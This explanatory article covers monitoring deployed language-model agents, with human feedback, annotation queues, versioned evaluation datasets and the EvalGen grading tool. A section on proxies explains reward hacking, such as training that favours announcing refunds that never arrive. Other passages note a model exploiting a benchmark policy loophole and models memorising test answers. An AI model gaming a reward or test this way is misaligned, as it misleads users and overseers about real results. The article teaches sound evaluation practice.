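# Human feedback and evaluation datasets in the monitoring of deployed language-model agents

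## How a deployed agent is monitored and where human feedback enters

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions. It receives a request, calls tools such as a document search or a payment system, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer or a finished piece of work. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and search internal documents. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does for real users and judging whether it did the right thing. Users, expert reviewers and other models make these judgments. Teams use the judgments to change the agent, then record the changed agent's sessions.

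Testing an agent before release is not enough. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that controlled test environments leave out much of what real users do, and that the same input can lead to different behaviour from one run to the next.

### One session, from request to changed agent

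In an invented example, a customer of an online shop writes that the $84 coffee grinder she ordered arrived with a cracked lid, and she asks for her money back. The shop's support agent verifies her identity, finds the order and searches the policy documents. It retrieves the page on returning opened goods, which allows store credit minus a 15% fee, but not the policy for goods that arrive broken, which gives a full refund to the card. The agent calls the refund tool, which adds $71.40 of credit to her account, and tells her that her refund has gone through. She clicks the thumbs-up and leaves.

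The software around the agent stores a trace, which is a full record of the session's inputs, model calls, tool calls, outputs and timings. For example, *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal question-answering assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that stores, for each answer, the user's query, any rewording of it, the documents retrieved, the prompts and the time each component took.

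The grinder session was healthy by every operational measure, since the servers were up, no call returned an error and the reply came quickly. Rao and colleagues separate operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. An error rate counts only failed calls, and the refund tool did what the agent requested. To catch the mistake, someone needs a standard for what should have happened, but for live traffic the right answer often arrives late, costs money to establish, or never becomes available.

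An agent's closing message is not enough to judge whether it succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes the record of a session from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the session ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

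On Wednesday the customer writes again because nothing has reached her card. Her thumbs-up was explicit feedback, a judgment given on purpose, while her return is implicit feedback, behaviour that the team reads as a judgment. Both can become scores on the Monday trace. Langfuse's *Monitoring*, a guide from a vendor of tracing software, lists the ways a score is added: a reviewer enters it by hand, an automatic evaluator computes it, or the application sends it after an event such as a support ticket reopening.

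A rule sends any trace with a reopened ticket to the shop's annotation queue, a list of traces waiting for human reviewers to label them under set instructions. A support specialist opens the trace, notices the wrong policy page and writes down what the agent should have done. An engineer turns this into a test case containing the customer's message, the order record and the criteria for a pass. For the agent to pass, the payment database must record an $84 refund to the card, and the reply must state the amount and where it went. The case then becomes part of the shop's evaluation dataset, its stored set of such cases.

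Next the engineer rewrites the agent's instructions so that it checks for damage before choosing a policy, and runs the new version on the whole dataset. This is offline evaluation, which is done away from live users and is partly meant to catch regressions, changes that make an agent worse at something it used to do well. The new case is not enough by itself, because an agent that refunded everybody in full would pass it. Anthropic recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, which its staff learned from teaching Claude when to search the web and when to answer from memory. So the engineer adds a customer who opened the box and changed her mind, and who does owe the fee. Each case also needs several runs, since a single pass may be luck. An agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

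If the new version performs well, the shop can try it in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares outcomes. After release, online evaluation scores live traffic.

Logging what agents do is much more common than evaluating it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025, found that 89% of respondents had some form of logging for their agents, 52% ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. Among those with agents already in production, 45% ran online evaluations and 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells software for logging and evaluating agents, so companies that don't yet evaluate theirs are potential customers. The 1,340 respondents chose to answer a public survey, and 63% of them worked in technology and about half at companies with fewer than 100 staff. The order of the three figures is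 therefore probably more reliable than their size.

### Checking a step, a trace and a conversation

The grinder session went wrong at one step, the policy search, and the error wasn't visible in the final message. An agent can also call the wrong tool or take needless steps and still reach a correct answer, then fail the next time it follows the same route. LangChain's *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026) therefore recommends separate checks for single steps, whole traces and conversations.

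A single-step check tests whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments, for example whether it searched for the damage policy when given this message and this order. These checks run quickly, cost little, and show which step failed. About half of LangChain's own test cases for agents are single-step checks.

Checking a whole trace covers the final reply, the steps the agent took and the state it left behind. LangChain recommends testing for an exact sequence of tool calls only when the order matters for correctness or safety, such as verifying identity before paying out, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. Anthropic reports a case where even the success criteria were too narrow. Its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a public customer-service benchmark after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served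 the simulated customer better. Anthropic considers this a better solution than the expected one, though a real airline might have agreed that it was a failure.

Other failures appear only across a whole conversation, because every reply can be reasonable while the customer's problem remains unsolved. To judge this, a team has to wait until the conversation ends, work out what the customer wanted, and find out whether she got it. In the grinder example, that means joining Monday's trace to Wednesday's. LangChain divides conversations more finely, recording one trace per turn and calling the whole conversation a "thread". Conversations are also hard to replay as tests, since a scripted customer's next line stops making sense once the agent responds differently. LangChain's workaround is to take a real conversation up to its last turn and have the agent produce only that turn.

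### Where the judgments come from

Each of these checks needs a source of judgment, and the sources differ in how much traffic they cover and what they measure. One such source is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, usually against a rubric (written criteria for a good answer).

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Delay | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | The few sessions users choose to rate | Almost nothing per rating | Seconds for a click, days for a complaint | The satisfaction of those who respond, given what they could see |
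| Implicit feedback | Potentially every session | Cheap to collect, laborious to interpret | Seconds to days | What users did next |
| Expert reviewers | A small sample | High | Hours to weeks | Whether the session meets a professional standard |
| LLM judges | As much traffic as the team pays for | One or more model calls per check | Seconds to minutes | Whether the output fits the rubric, as the judge model applies it |

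Explicit feedback can be sparse. NVIDIA's assistant handled about 2,000 queries a week, and users left 495 thumbs-down in its first three months, or roughly one for every fifty queries if the volume held steady. Shukla and colleagues report that users flagged bad answers more readily than good ones, seldom gave reasons, and sometimes gave reasons that missed the actual fault. A thumbs-down therefore identifies a session worth reading, but someone still has to diagnose the problem. The NVIDIA team traced 26 of the 495 complaints to routing errors, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. It attributed about another 3.2% to bad rewordings of the query, an estimate based on reading about half the sample. The team went on to fix these two faults, which together accounted for fewer than one complaint in ten.

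Implicit feedback is more plentiful than explicit feedback but harder to interpret. A customer who stops writing may have her answer or may have given up. Langfuse points out that both kinds of feedback measure quality only as the user perceived it. The customer with the broken grinder gave an honest thumbs-up on Monday because she believed what the agent had told her.

Expert reviewers can check the policy themselves, but there are too few of them to review every request. LangChain estimates that one person can meaningfully assess 50 to 100 traces an hour, so an agent with 1,000 requests a day would need 10 to 20 hours of review daily. Airbnb tried making labelling part of its support staff's job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts replies for these staff. Forty of them labelled more than 5,000 live cases while serving customers, about 11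 a day each. They marked which of two drafts was better, whether they used it and why, whether the retrieved documents were relevant, and what was missing.

Their labels were also better than those from the company's earlier process, in which annotators worked from spreadsheets after the conversation. Human and automated checkers compared each label with what the staff member had done in the case. The agreement score was 0.92 for document relevance, compared with 0.44 under the old process, and 0.83 for preferences, compared with 0.64. Both the tool and the setting had changed, so a further experiment kept the tool the same and varied only the timing. Labelling during the conversation instead of afterwards made a significant difference only to the question of what knowledge was missing, where agreement rose from 64% to 76.5%, apparently because people forget what they had to look up sooner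 than they forget which draft they liked.

LLM judges can evaluate the traffic that experts cannot review, but LangChain suggests starting with 10% of live traces to contain the cost. A judge's scores depend on its rubric and the material it is given. A judge instructed to check whether the grinder reply followed the retrieved policy would have passed it, because the agent did follow the page it had found. Judges also have biases, such as scoring longer answers higher, so a team has to compare their scores with human labels before relying on them.

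### What feedback can change

The specialist's correction on the grinder trace can go to four places, and two of them leave the agent exactly as it was.

A failure can be added to the evaluation dataset as a case that later versions of the agent must pass. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures a good start. Each addition changes the test, so a score means little unless the team records which version of the dataset it used.

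Human feedback can go to the judge as a worked example in its prompt or a new line in its rubric. For example, the new line might require the reply to follow the policy that applies, regardless of which policy the agent retrieved. The average score may then drop overnight even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

Feedback can also go to a third destination, the prompt and the rules around the agent, where it does change behaviour, often the same day. Agent Gym, a framework that Google Cloud staff published in August 2026, leaves the agent itself unchanged and adds a layer of correction rules that edit its output (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *AGENT GYM*). An expert reviews a case and describes the right result in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule consisting of a correction and the conditions under which it applies. Ordinary code then checks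 that the rule is well formed, that it matches the case at hand, and that it does not match other cases in a stored sample. If the rule does match other cases, the model narrows the conditions and the check runs again, up to three times. A rule that still matches too many cases goes to the expert with a warning, and no rule takes effect until a person approves it. The original output is kept alongside the corrected one, and anyone with the authority can switch a rule off.

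This lets the expert correct a problem without an engineer or retraining. The evidence for it is slight, since the framework has been built only for invoice processing and the paper reports no results from live use. The paper also describes the checks as guaranteeing a rule's correctness, which is too strong, because they compare the rule with a sample of past cases and the next invoice may resemble none of them. Rules accumulate, and the current version does not track how each one performs. Finally, a layer that edits finished output suits an agent that produces documents. It would not have helped with the grinder agent, which had already issued the credit before there was any output to correct.

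Finally, feedback can change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. NVIDIA did this to address its routing errors. It fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) a model with 8 billion parameters to replace one with 70 billion, which kept accuracy at 96% and cut the delay by 70%. Airbnb's live labels shortened its retraining cycle from three months to weeks. But when Zhao and colleagues trained the reply-writing model only on the drafts that staff clearly preferred, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766 while the score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The helpfulness score came from models, one of them trained to predict preferences, so part of the gain may reflect the reply-writing model learning to produce what those models score highly.

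### When a measure becomes a target

Staff preference in the Airbnb experiment was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal that matters. All the feedback in this loop is a proxy too. A rough proxy is good enough for finding bad sessions, but training relies on the proxy more heavily.

Human ratings are too scarce to score every output during training, so developers often train a reward model on a stock of human judgments to predict how a person would judge a new output. Reinforcement learning then uses these predictions, or users' votes directly, as a score called the reward. The language model produces many outputs, and training shifts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Because the procedure uses only the score and not the purpose behind it, training can find and reinforce ways of raising the reward that do not serve that purpose. This is called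 reward hacking. Rao and colleagues cite the general version, Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control.

The grinder session would count as a success in a training set built from thumbs-up clicks. The customer clicked because the agent announced a refund, so training on many such sessions would favour announcing refunds, whether or not the money arrives. If the reward were the absence of a follow-up message, training would favour any reply that discourages customers from writing back.

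Airbnb addressed this by adding a second signal, keeping only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted in the live case. Helpfulness fell to 0.718, losing most of its gain, but the citation score rose to 0.137, above where it had started. A plausible reason is that adopting a draft meant sending it to a customer, who might write back if it was wrong.

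## From a logged session to a versioned test case

Turning a session such as the cracked-grinder complaint into a test case involves choices that affect later scores, and software vendors handle these choices differently. Langfuse and LangSmith (made by LangChain) specialise in language-model applications. Datadog is a general monitoring company with a product for agents. MLflow is an open-source project for tracking machine-learning work, and the data company Databricks offers a hosted version of it.

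### Which sessions people read

A routing rule has a filter, a sampling rate and a destination. *Annotate traces to improve LLM quality with Datadog Agent Observability*, by Hoover and Potts, lists common filters: a low score from an automatic evaluator, a thumbs-down, an error or retry, and a slow reply. LangChain's examples for LangSmith are sending every trace with negative feedback to an annotation queue and sending 10% of all traces there for spot checks.

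Products differ in how much of a session a rule can check. Datadog's *Automation Rules* describes rules that check one span at a time, where a span is a single recorded operation such as a model call or a tool call. A rule checks each span as it arrives and cannot combine several, so it can't pick out sessions with more than five tool calls. It also skips everything that arrived before someone saved the rule. The shop's rule about reopened tickets would be awkward to build this way, because nobody had reopened the ticket when Monday's spans arrived. Staff would probably have to find the trace and add it by hand.

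A LangSmith rule can send a conversation to a reviewer once it has been inactive for a set time, ten minutes by default. The reviewer receives everything in the conversation from the previous seven days. If the shop's software filed Monday's and Wednesday's messages under the same conversation, the reviewer would see both. If the customer had waited until the following Tuesday to write again, Monday's mistake would have been left out of what the reviewer received. LangSmith can also apply a new rule to past traces.

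Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* and Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues* describe queues that people fill by selecting traces for review. Both products also let a team's own program add traces, so the shop could write the reopened-ticket rule itself.

### Why the reviewed sessions fail more often than the rest

Rules mostly select suspicious sessions, which is sensible for finding faults but makes a simple count of those faults misleading. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 sessions in a month and 2,000 get a thumbs-down. The team reviews all 2,000, plus a random 1% of the other 98,000.

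| Group | Traces | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 1,200 |
| No thumbs-down | 98,000 | 980 | 98 (10%) | 9,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,980 | 1,298 | 11,000 |

Dividing the failures found by the traces reviewed gives 1,298 / 2,980, or 43.6%. That is the failure rate among the sessions on the reviewers' list. To estimate the agent's failure rate, the team has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

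0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.0%

Equivalently, each reviewed trace without a thumbs-down has a weight of 100, and each thumbs-down trace has a weight of 1. With 980 random reviews, the margin of error on the 11.0% is about ±1.8 percentage points.

The pooled figure also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If reviewers checked only half as many random traces next month, the figure would rise to 50.2% even if the agent performed the same.

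By this estimate, users flagged 1,200 of 11,000 failures, so about nine in ten, including the grinder session, went without a thumbs-down. An older LangSmith guide recommends sending a random sample to reviewers because user feedback may be biased. At LangChain's estimate of 50 to 100 traces an hour, the 2,980 reviews would take 30 to 60 hours.

The team can calculate the weights later only if each trace is labeled with the rule that selected it and the sampling rate. The tools' limits can also distort a sample. Datadog lets a rule send at most 5% of matching traces to a queue, so someone would have to select the 2,000 thumbs-down traces in bulk. A queue holds 1,000 records and the rule pauses once it is full, so a queue that fills up on the 20th contains nothing from the end of the month. Rules check spans, so a random sample has to be limited to the top-level span of each trace. Otherwise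 a session with 40 spans gets 40 chances of selection. LangChain's two example rules overlap because a random tenth of all traces will include some with negative feedback, so the team has to count each trace only once.

A team needs to keep its collection of known failures separate from its representative sample. Each row in the collection is a fault that the team wants to stay fixed. A good agent should pass nearly all of these cases, but its score doesn't show how often customers encounter failures. A representative sample is drawn at random and includes the many sessions that went well, so its score estimates live performance as long as traffic stays similar. Adding last week's worst sessions to the sample would overrepresent failures, and the score would no longer be a valid estimate.

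### From the reviewer's answers to a dataset row

Reviewers answer the questions in a label schema, which fixes the wording of each question and the permitted answers. The shop might ask whether the right amount went to the right place (pass or fail), which step went wrong first (a choice from a list), and what the agent should have done (free text).

Datadog's *Annotation Queues* supports yes/no labels, categories, numbers and text, and a reviewer can add a pass/fail verdict and an explanation. In LangSmith, a follow-up question can stay hidden until an earlier answer makes it relevant. For example, a question about which step was faulty can appear only after the reviewer marks a refund as a fail. If the reviewer later changes the verdict to a pass, LangSmith deletes the answer to that question. Langfuse calls its question definitions "score configs" and has a separate place for a corrected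 output.

Databricks divides questions for reviewers into feedback, which judges what the agent did, and expectations, which supply the correct answer. The pass/fail verdict and the faulty step are feedback, while what the agent should have done is an expectation. A new version of the agent will write a different reply, which can be graded against the expectation but not by the old verdict. Databricks accepts only expectations when people review dataset rows. Databricks' *Create and manage labeling schemas* explains that it also reserves certain question names for its built-in LLM judges, so that a reviewer's list of expected facts goes straight to the judge that checks correctness.

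Teams often change their questions as they learn what the failures look like. Editing a question in Databricks changes it in every queue that uses it. Datadog leaves existing labels unchanged and shows later reviewers the new schema. Either way, answers to two different questions can end up under one label, so a team that wants to change a question's meaning would do better to create a new question.

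Reviewers may also disagree about the same trace, and Datadog's two ways of combining their answers can give different results. Suppose two reviewers blame the policy search for the grinder error and one blames the refund tool. If the team builds the dataset row directly from the labels, Datadog keeps only the categories that every reviewer chose, which leaves an empty list. If the team uses a "final score" instead, Datadog suggests the policy search, because more than half the reviewers chose it, and a person has to approve the suggestion.

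Ties on yes/no labels are riskier. When Datadog combines labels directly, it resolves a tie as "true", so the result depends on how the question is worded. If two reviewers split over "Was the refund correct?", the row will record that it was correct, but it would record the opposite if the question had been "Was the refund wrong?" Datadog keeps each reviewer's original answer, so a team can apply a different rule afterwards.

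Next, someone has to choose which text the dataset will treat as the right answer. Datadog offers the agent's actual output, the reviewers' labels or the final score. The actual output is fine for a session that went well, but for the grinder session it would store $71.40 of shop credit as the correct result. A LangSmith rule that automatically adds failed traces to a dataset has the same problem, because it copies their outputs along with their inputs. LangSmith's default layout shows reviewers a read-only trace, so a team has to switch to the classic layout to let them edit the output before saving it.

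With the correction in place, the grinder row could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message, her order record, and the returns policies as they stood on Monday |
| Expected output | The payment database shows $84 refunded to the card, and the reply states the amount and where it went |
| Metadata | Wrong policy page; selected by the reopened-ticket rule, which takes every matching trace |
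| Source | The identifier of Monday's trace |

The policies belong in the row because Datadog's *Datasets* defines the input as all the information the agent can access during the task. If the row contains only the customer's message, the expected answer may become wrong when the shop changes its returns policy.

The source identifier lets an engineer look up what happened. Langfuse's *Datasets* shows how to link a row to a trace and, if needed, to one step within it. In MLflow's *Evaluation Datasets SDK Reference*, each row can have only one source, which may be a person, a document or a trace. A trace can be deleted while a row still links to it. Datadog normally keeps an annotated trace for 90 days from the annotation, or for the company's own retention period if that is longer, so the row itself should contain anything the test needs.

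Export formats affect what a team can do outside the product. Datadog's spreadsheet export has one line per trace and a separate column for each reviewer's answer to each label, which makes disagreement easy to measure. It contains only summaries of the input and output, so getting the full spans takes a second request. LangChain's *Manage datasets* lists common data formats and the format OpenAI uses for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning format makes it easy to train a model on a test set, which then no longer tests that model fairly. Deleting a queue in Datadog removes its labels from the traces, so it is worth exporting them first. MLflow leaves reviewers' answers in place.

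| | Langfuse | Datadog | MLflow on Databricks | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How traces reach a queue | By hand or through the team's own program | By hand, or by a rule that checks single spans | By hand or through the team's own program | By hand, or by a rule that checks single runs or whole conversations |
| What reviewers record | Scores, comments and corrected outputs | Labels, with optional verdicts and explanations | Feedback and expectations | Rubric answers, some of them conditional |
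| Where the row's correct answer comes from | An expected output that an expert adds | The agent's output, reviewers' labels or a final score | An expectation on the trace or the row | The trace's output, which reviewers can edit in the classic layout |
| Getting a dataset out | Through its programming interface | Through its programming interface; queues also export as spreadsheets | A table in Databricks' data catalogue | Spreadsheet, JSON lines or OpenAI's fine-tuning format |

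### Labelling an agent's steps

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent passed parts of a trivia question to two other agents. The final answer, the actor Bill McCutcheon, was correct, so the trace as a whole would pass. But one agent spent eight rounds of searching on an unhelpful question and proposed Charlie Chaplin and then Marlon Brando. The other checked whether McCutcheon was an actor, reasoned that he was a software engineer, and answered "yes" anyway.

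Annotrace is a tool for labelling such runs step by step. It reads six trace formats, including those of Langfuse and LangSmith, and converts each run into an ordered list of steps. Every step has an actor, a kind (such as a decision or a tool call) and a depth, which shows who delegated it to whom. Some systems store an agent's whole working in one block of text. In one such format, Annotrace splits the block into steps, each a cycle of thinking, acting and reading the response. If a step contains smaller steps, people label only the smaller ones, so nobody labels the same event twice.

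Huang and colleagues tested how Annotrace splits traces by running it on 40 runs that researchers had previously divided by hand. It reproduced all 235 units, which is good evidence that it can divide this kind of trace, but the test doesn't show whether anyone's labels are right.

The annotator writes the questions, but a language model can propose a first set after reading ten randomly chosen runs. The model can also answer the questions before the annotator does. This saves time, but annotators may accept a plausible suggestion they wouldn't have reached alone, which would inflate later agreement between them and the model.

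Annotrace measures agreement between any two annotators, human or model. In the published test, two models labelled the same six runs and agreed on 91% of 22 answers, which is 20 of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators use two labels equally often, they will agree by chance half the time. Putting in 20/22 and 50% gives

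κ = (0.909 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.82

which matches the kappa that Huang and colleagues report. The models covered 82% of the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when one label dominates, as it does with agents, because most steps in most sessions are correct. If both annotators marked 95% of steps as correct, they would agree by chance on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement on 20 out of 22 steps would then give a kappa of about 0.04.

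The published figure is still weak evidence that the labels are reliable. The 22 answers come from only six runs, and even if they were independent, they would be compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 71% to 99%. More importantly, both annotators were models, which may misread a step in the same way. Their agreement shows that they label consistently with each other, but a comparison with human labels is needed to check whether they label correctly.

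### What a version records

All four products keep a history of changes to a dataset. Langfuse creates a new version, identified by a timestamp, whenever someone adds, changes, deletes or archives a row. Changes to the dataset's schema, which controls what fields a row may contain, do not create a version. LangChain's LangSmith works similarly, and also lets a team give a version a readable tag such as "prod".

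Datadog numbers dataset versions from 0. According to Datadog, adding, changing or deleting records creates a new version. But Datadog's *List Agent Observability dataset versions*, the reference page for a preview feature, links the creation of a version to an experiment using the dataset. A team that relies on these numbers can check whether an edit alone creates a version by editing a row and then listing the versions. For MLflow, Databricks' *Evaluation Datasets* describes a version history and a record of which evaluation runs and agent versions used each row.

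Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog supply the latest version of a test unless someone asks for a particular one, so a script that runs every night may use a different test from one night to the next. Datadog may also delete a version that nobody has used for 90 days, which would make it impossible to rerun the test behind a reported score.

A split is a named part of a dataset. Teams use splits to separate the rows they use to improve the agent from a held-out set, which they never use for tuning. The engineer wrote the new damage-check instruction while looking at the grinder row, so passing that row shows only that the instruction works there. Testing whether it works more generally requires other damaged-goods cases that she hasn't seen. Rows from the same conversation should go into the same split, because otherwise the agent could be tuned on a near-copy of a held-out row. LangSmith looks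 up splits as of a particular dataset version.

To interpret a score later, a team needs to record at least four things with it: the dataset version and split, the agent version (including its model and tools), the prompt, and the judge (including its model and rubric). If two of them change at once, the team can't tell which one moved the score.

An invented example shows how scores can mislead when the dataset version is missing. Agent A passes 164 of 200 rows, a score of 82%. The team then adds 50 sessions from live traffic in which agent A failed. On the new version of 250 rows, the unchanged agent A still passes 164, so its score drops to 65.6%. Agent B then passes 175 of the 250, or 70%. On a chart that shows only the percentages, agent B looks 12 points worse than agent A, although it is 4.4 points better on the same version of the dataset.

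That gain could still hide a regression. Agent B might have passed 25 of the 50 new rows while failing 14 of the old rows that agent A passed. Its score on the original 200 rows would then be 75%, compared with agent A's 82%. The team has to compare results row by row, or at least report the old and new rows separately.

The 65.6% also assumes that agent A would fail all 50 new rows again. Agents vary from run to run, and the team picked these sessions because they went badly. If agent A had a one-in-five chance of passing each row on a rerun, it would score about 69.6% on the new version, almost the same as agent B's score. So the team should rerun agent A several times instead of calculating its score from the old results.

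### When the test case is wrong

Some failures come from errors in the test case rather than in the agent. Langfuse (2025) introduced dataset versions with the example of a mistake in the expected output of item 9. Someone corrects the item, which creates a new version, and the next experiment uses that version. Langfuse describes the experiments before and after the correction as still comparable because each one shows which version it used. This is true for the unchanged items, but the team has to regrade the old agent's stored answer to item 9 against the corrected output, since an answer originally marked wrong may have been right.

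Defective rows account for a larger share of failures as the agent improves. Suppose 10 of 200 rows have expected answers that no good agent would give. If the agent scores 60%, 10 of its 80 failures come from bad rows. If it scores 94%, 10 of its 12 failures do, and an engineer who tries to fix those 12 will mostly be changing the agent to give wrong answers.

Public test sets show how common this can be. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks in which an agent repairs a fault in an open-source project and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that at least 59.4% of these tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that repaired every fault correctly could therefore still fail about 82 tasks, or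 16% of the full set.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI had chosen tasks that models struggled with, where bad tests are most likely to turn up. The failure rate among thumbs-down sessions doesn't apply to all customers for the same reason. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the expected repair can pass a faulty test that a different but correct repair would fail.

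Epoch AI also found errors in its own FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The corrected version, published in June 2026 and described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Scores from before and after the correction therefore come from different tests, and the "v2" in the name helps readers tell them apart.

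### Deleting a customer from a frozen version

A version is useful because it doesn't change, but a customer may ask a company to erase her data. In the European Union she has a legal right to ask, with some exceptions. Deleting the grinder row creates a new version, but the old one still contains her message. Langfuse lists it as a benefit that users can rerun old versions after rows are deleted. In Datadog the old version may eventually expire, but every experiment that uses it restarts the 90-day retention period. Copies of her message may also remain in exported spreadsheets or in the examples in a judge's prompt.

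The easiest solution is to remove her details before the row enters the dataset. The test needs an $84 grinder with a cracked lid, but the name and order number can be invented. If the shop didn't do this, it can use the source identifier to find the rows that came from her session, erase them from every version, and note that it can no longer reproduce the old scores exactly. If it stored results for each row, it can recalculate both agents' scores on the remaining 249 rows, and the change will be small. If agent B had passed the grinder row, for example, its score would go from 175 out of 250 (70%) to 174 out of 249 (69.9%).

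## EvalGen: grading criteria that change as people grade

People need criteria to grade an agent's outputs, but they often work out those criteria while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They saw it when developers tried EvalGen, a research tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs.

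### How EvalGen chooses its checks

EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. A developer starts with one prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language based on the prompt, such as a limit on length or a certain tone. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, or can grade at least five outputs before seeing any criteria. She also decides whether to check each criterion with ordinary code, which suits a word count, or with an LLM judge, which suits tone.

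GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, since some will crash and others won't test what the developer meant. Each check passes or fails an output. While EvalGen runs these checks on the whole batch, the developer gives each output she sees a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen chooses which outputs to show her, alternating between those that seem bad and those that seem fine based on the check results so far.

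When she stops grading, EvalGen keeps, for each criterion, the candidate that best matches her grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many good outputs. A thumbs-up applies to the whole output, so EvalGen treats that output as meeting every criterion.

### Measuring the match with human grades

EvalGen uses two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. In both cases the human grade decides what is good or bad. Alignment combines them as a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

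alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

A check that fails everything has perfect coverage but an alignment of 0.

Suppose a reviewer at the online shop grades ten refund replies, marking replies 1 to 4 bad and 5 to 10 good. Check A is code that looks for a dollar amount. Check B is a judge that decides whether the reply says where the money went.

| Checks | Replies failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
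|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.63 |
| B | 2, 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/6 = 0 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.79 |

Using both checks works better here because they catch different bad replies. But an extra check can also fail more good replies, so adding one isn't always an improvement.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that derives checks from a prompt's edit history without asking anyone which criteria matter. The two tasks were extracting information from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received 16 per task.

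| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48.3% | 48.3% | 66.5% | 54.4% |

EvalGen did as well as the other tool or better, with fewer checks, but neither tool's checks were good enough to trust alone. On the medical task they missed about 18 of the 27 bad outputs, and on the product task they failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the criteria may have fitted the grades better than an outsider's would.

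### What happened when practitioners graded

Nine people who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The prompt asked a model to extract up to three well-known entities, excluding hashtags, from each of 100 tweets. Eight participants were pleased with the suggested criteria. Participants were less sure that the finished checks matched their grades, giving answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

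One reason was that their criteria kept changing. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another only wanted the "#" removed. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character, so it matched only the second participant's grades. A participant also twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

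Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. Their sessions were too short to test this. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for items such as essays and CVs, and these practitioners also discovered their criteria piecemeal. Several of the researchers had worked on EvalGen, so the confirmation isn't fully independent. In an ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts revised their criteria after comparing outputs with a judge's scores, but made only minor edits because they couldn't immediately test the effect. How much drift researchers observe may therefore depend partly on how easy it is to change a rule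 in the tool.

### Which stored grades need another look

In the shop example, the eleventh refund reply has a problem the reviewer hadn't foreseen. It gives the right amount and the right card but promises that the money will arrive tomorrow, which depends on the customer's bank. She adds a rule against promising a date and fails the reply. She has already graded replies 6 and 8 as good, though they made the same promise.

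If she leaves those grades alone, the dataset will contain opposite grades for the same behaviour. If she corrects them, only four of the first ten replies count as good, so the agent's pass rate drops from 60% to 40% even though the replies haven't changed. The checks also appear to get worse, because they now catch three of six bad replies and fail one of four good ones, which lowers their alignment from 0.79 to 0.60.

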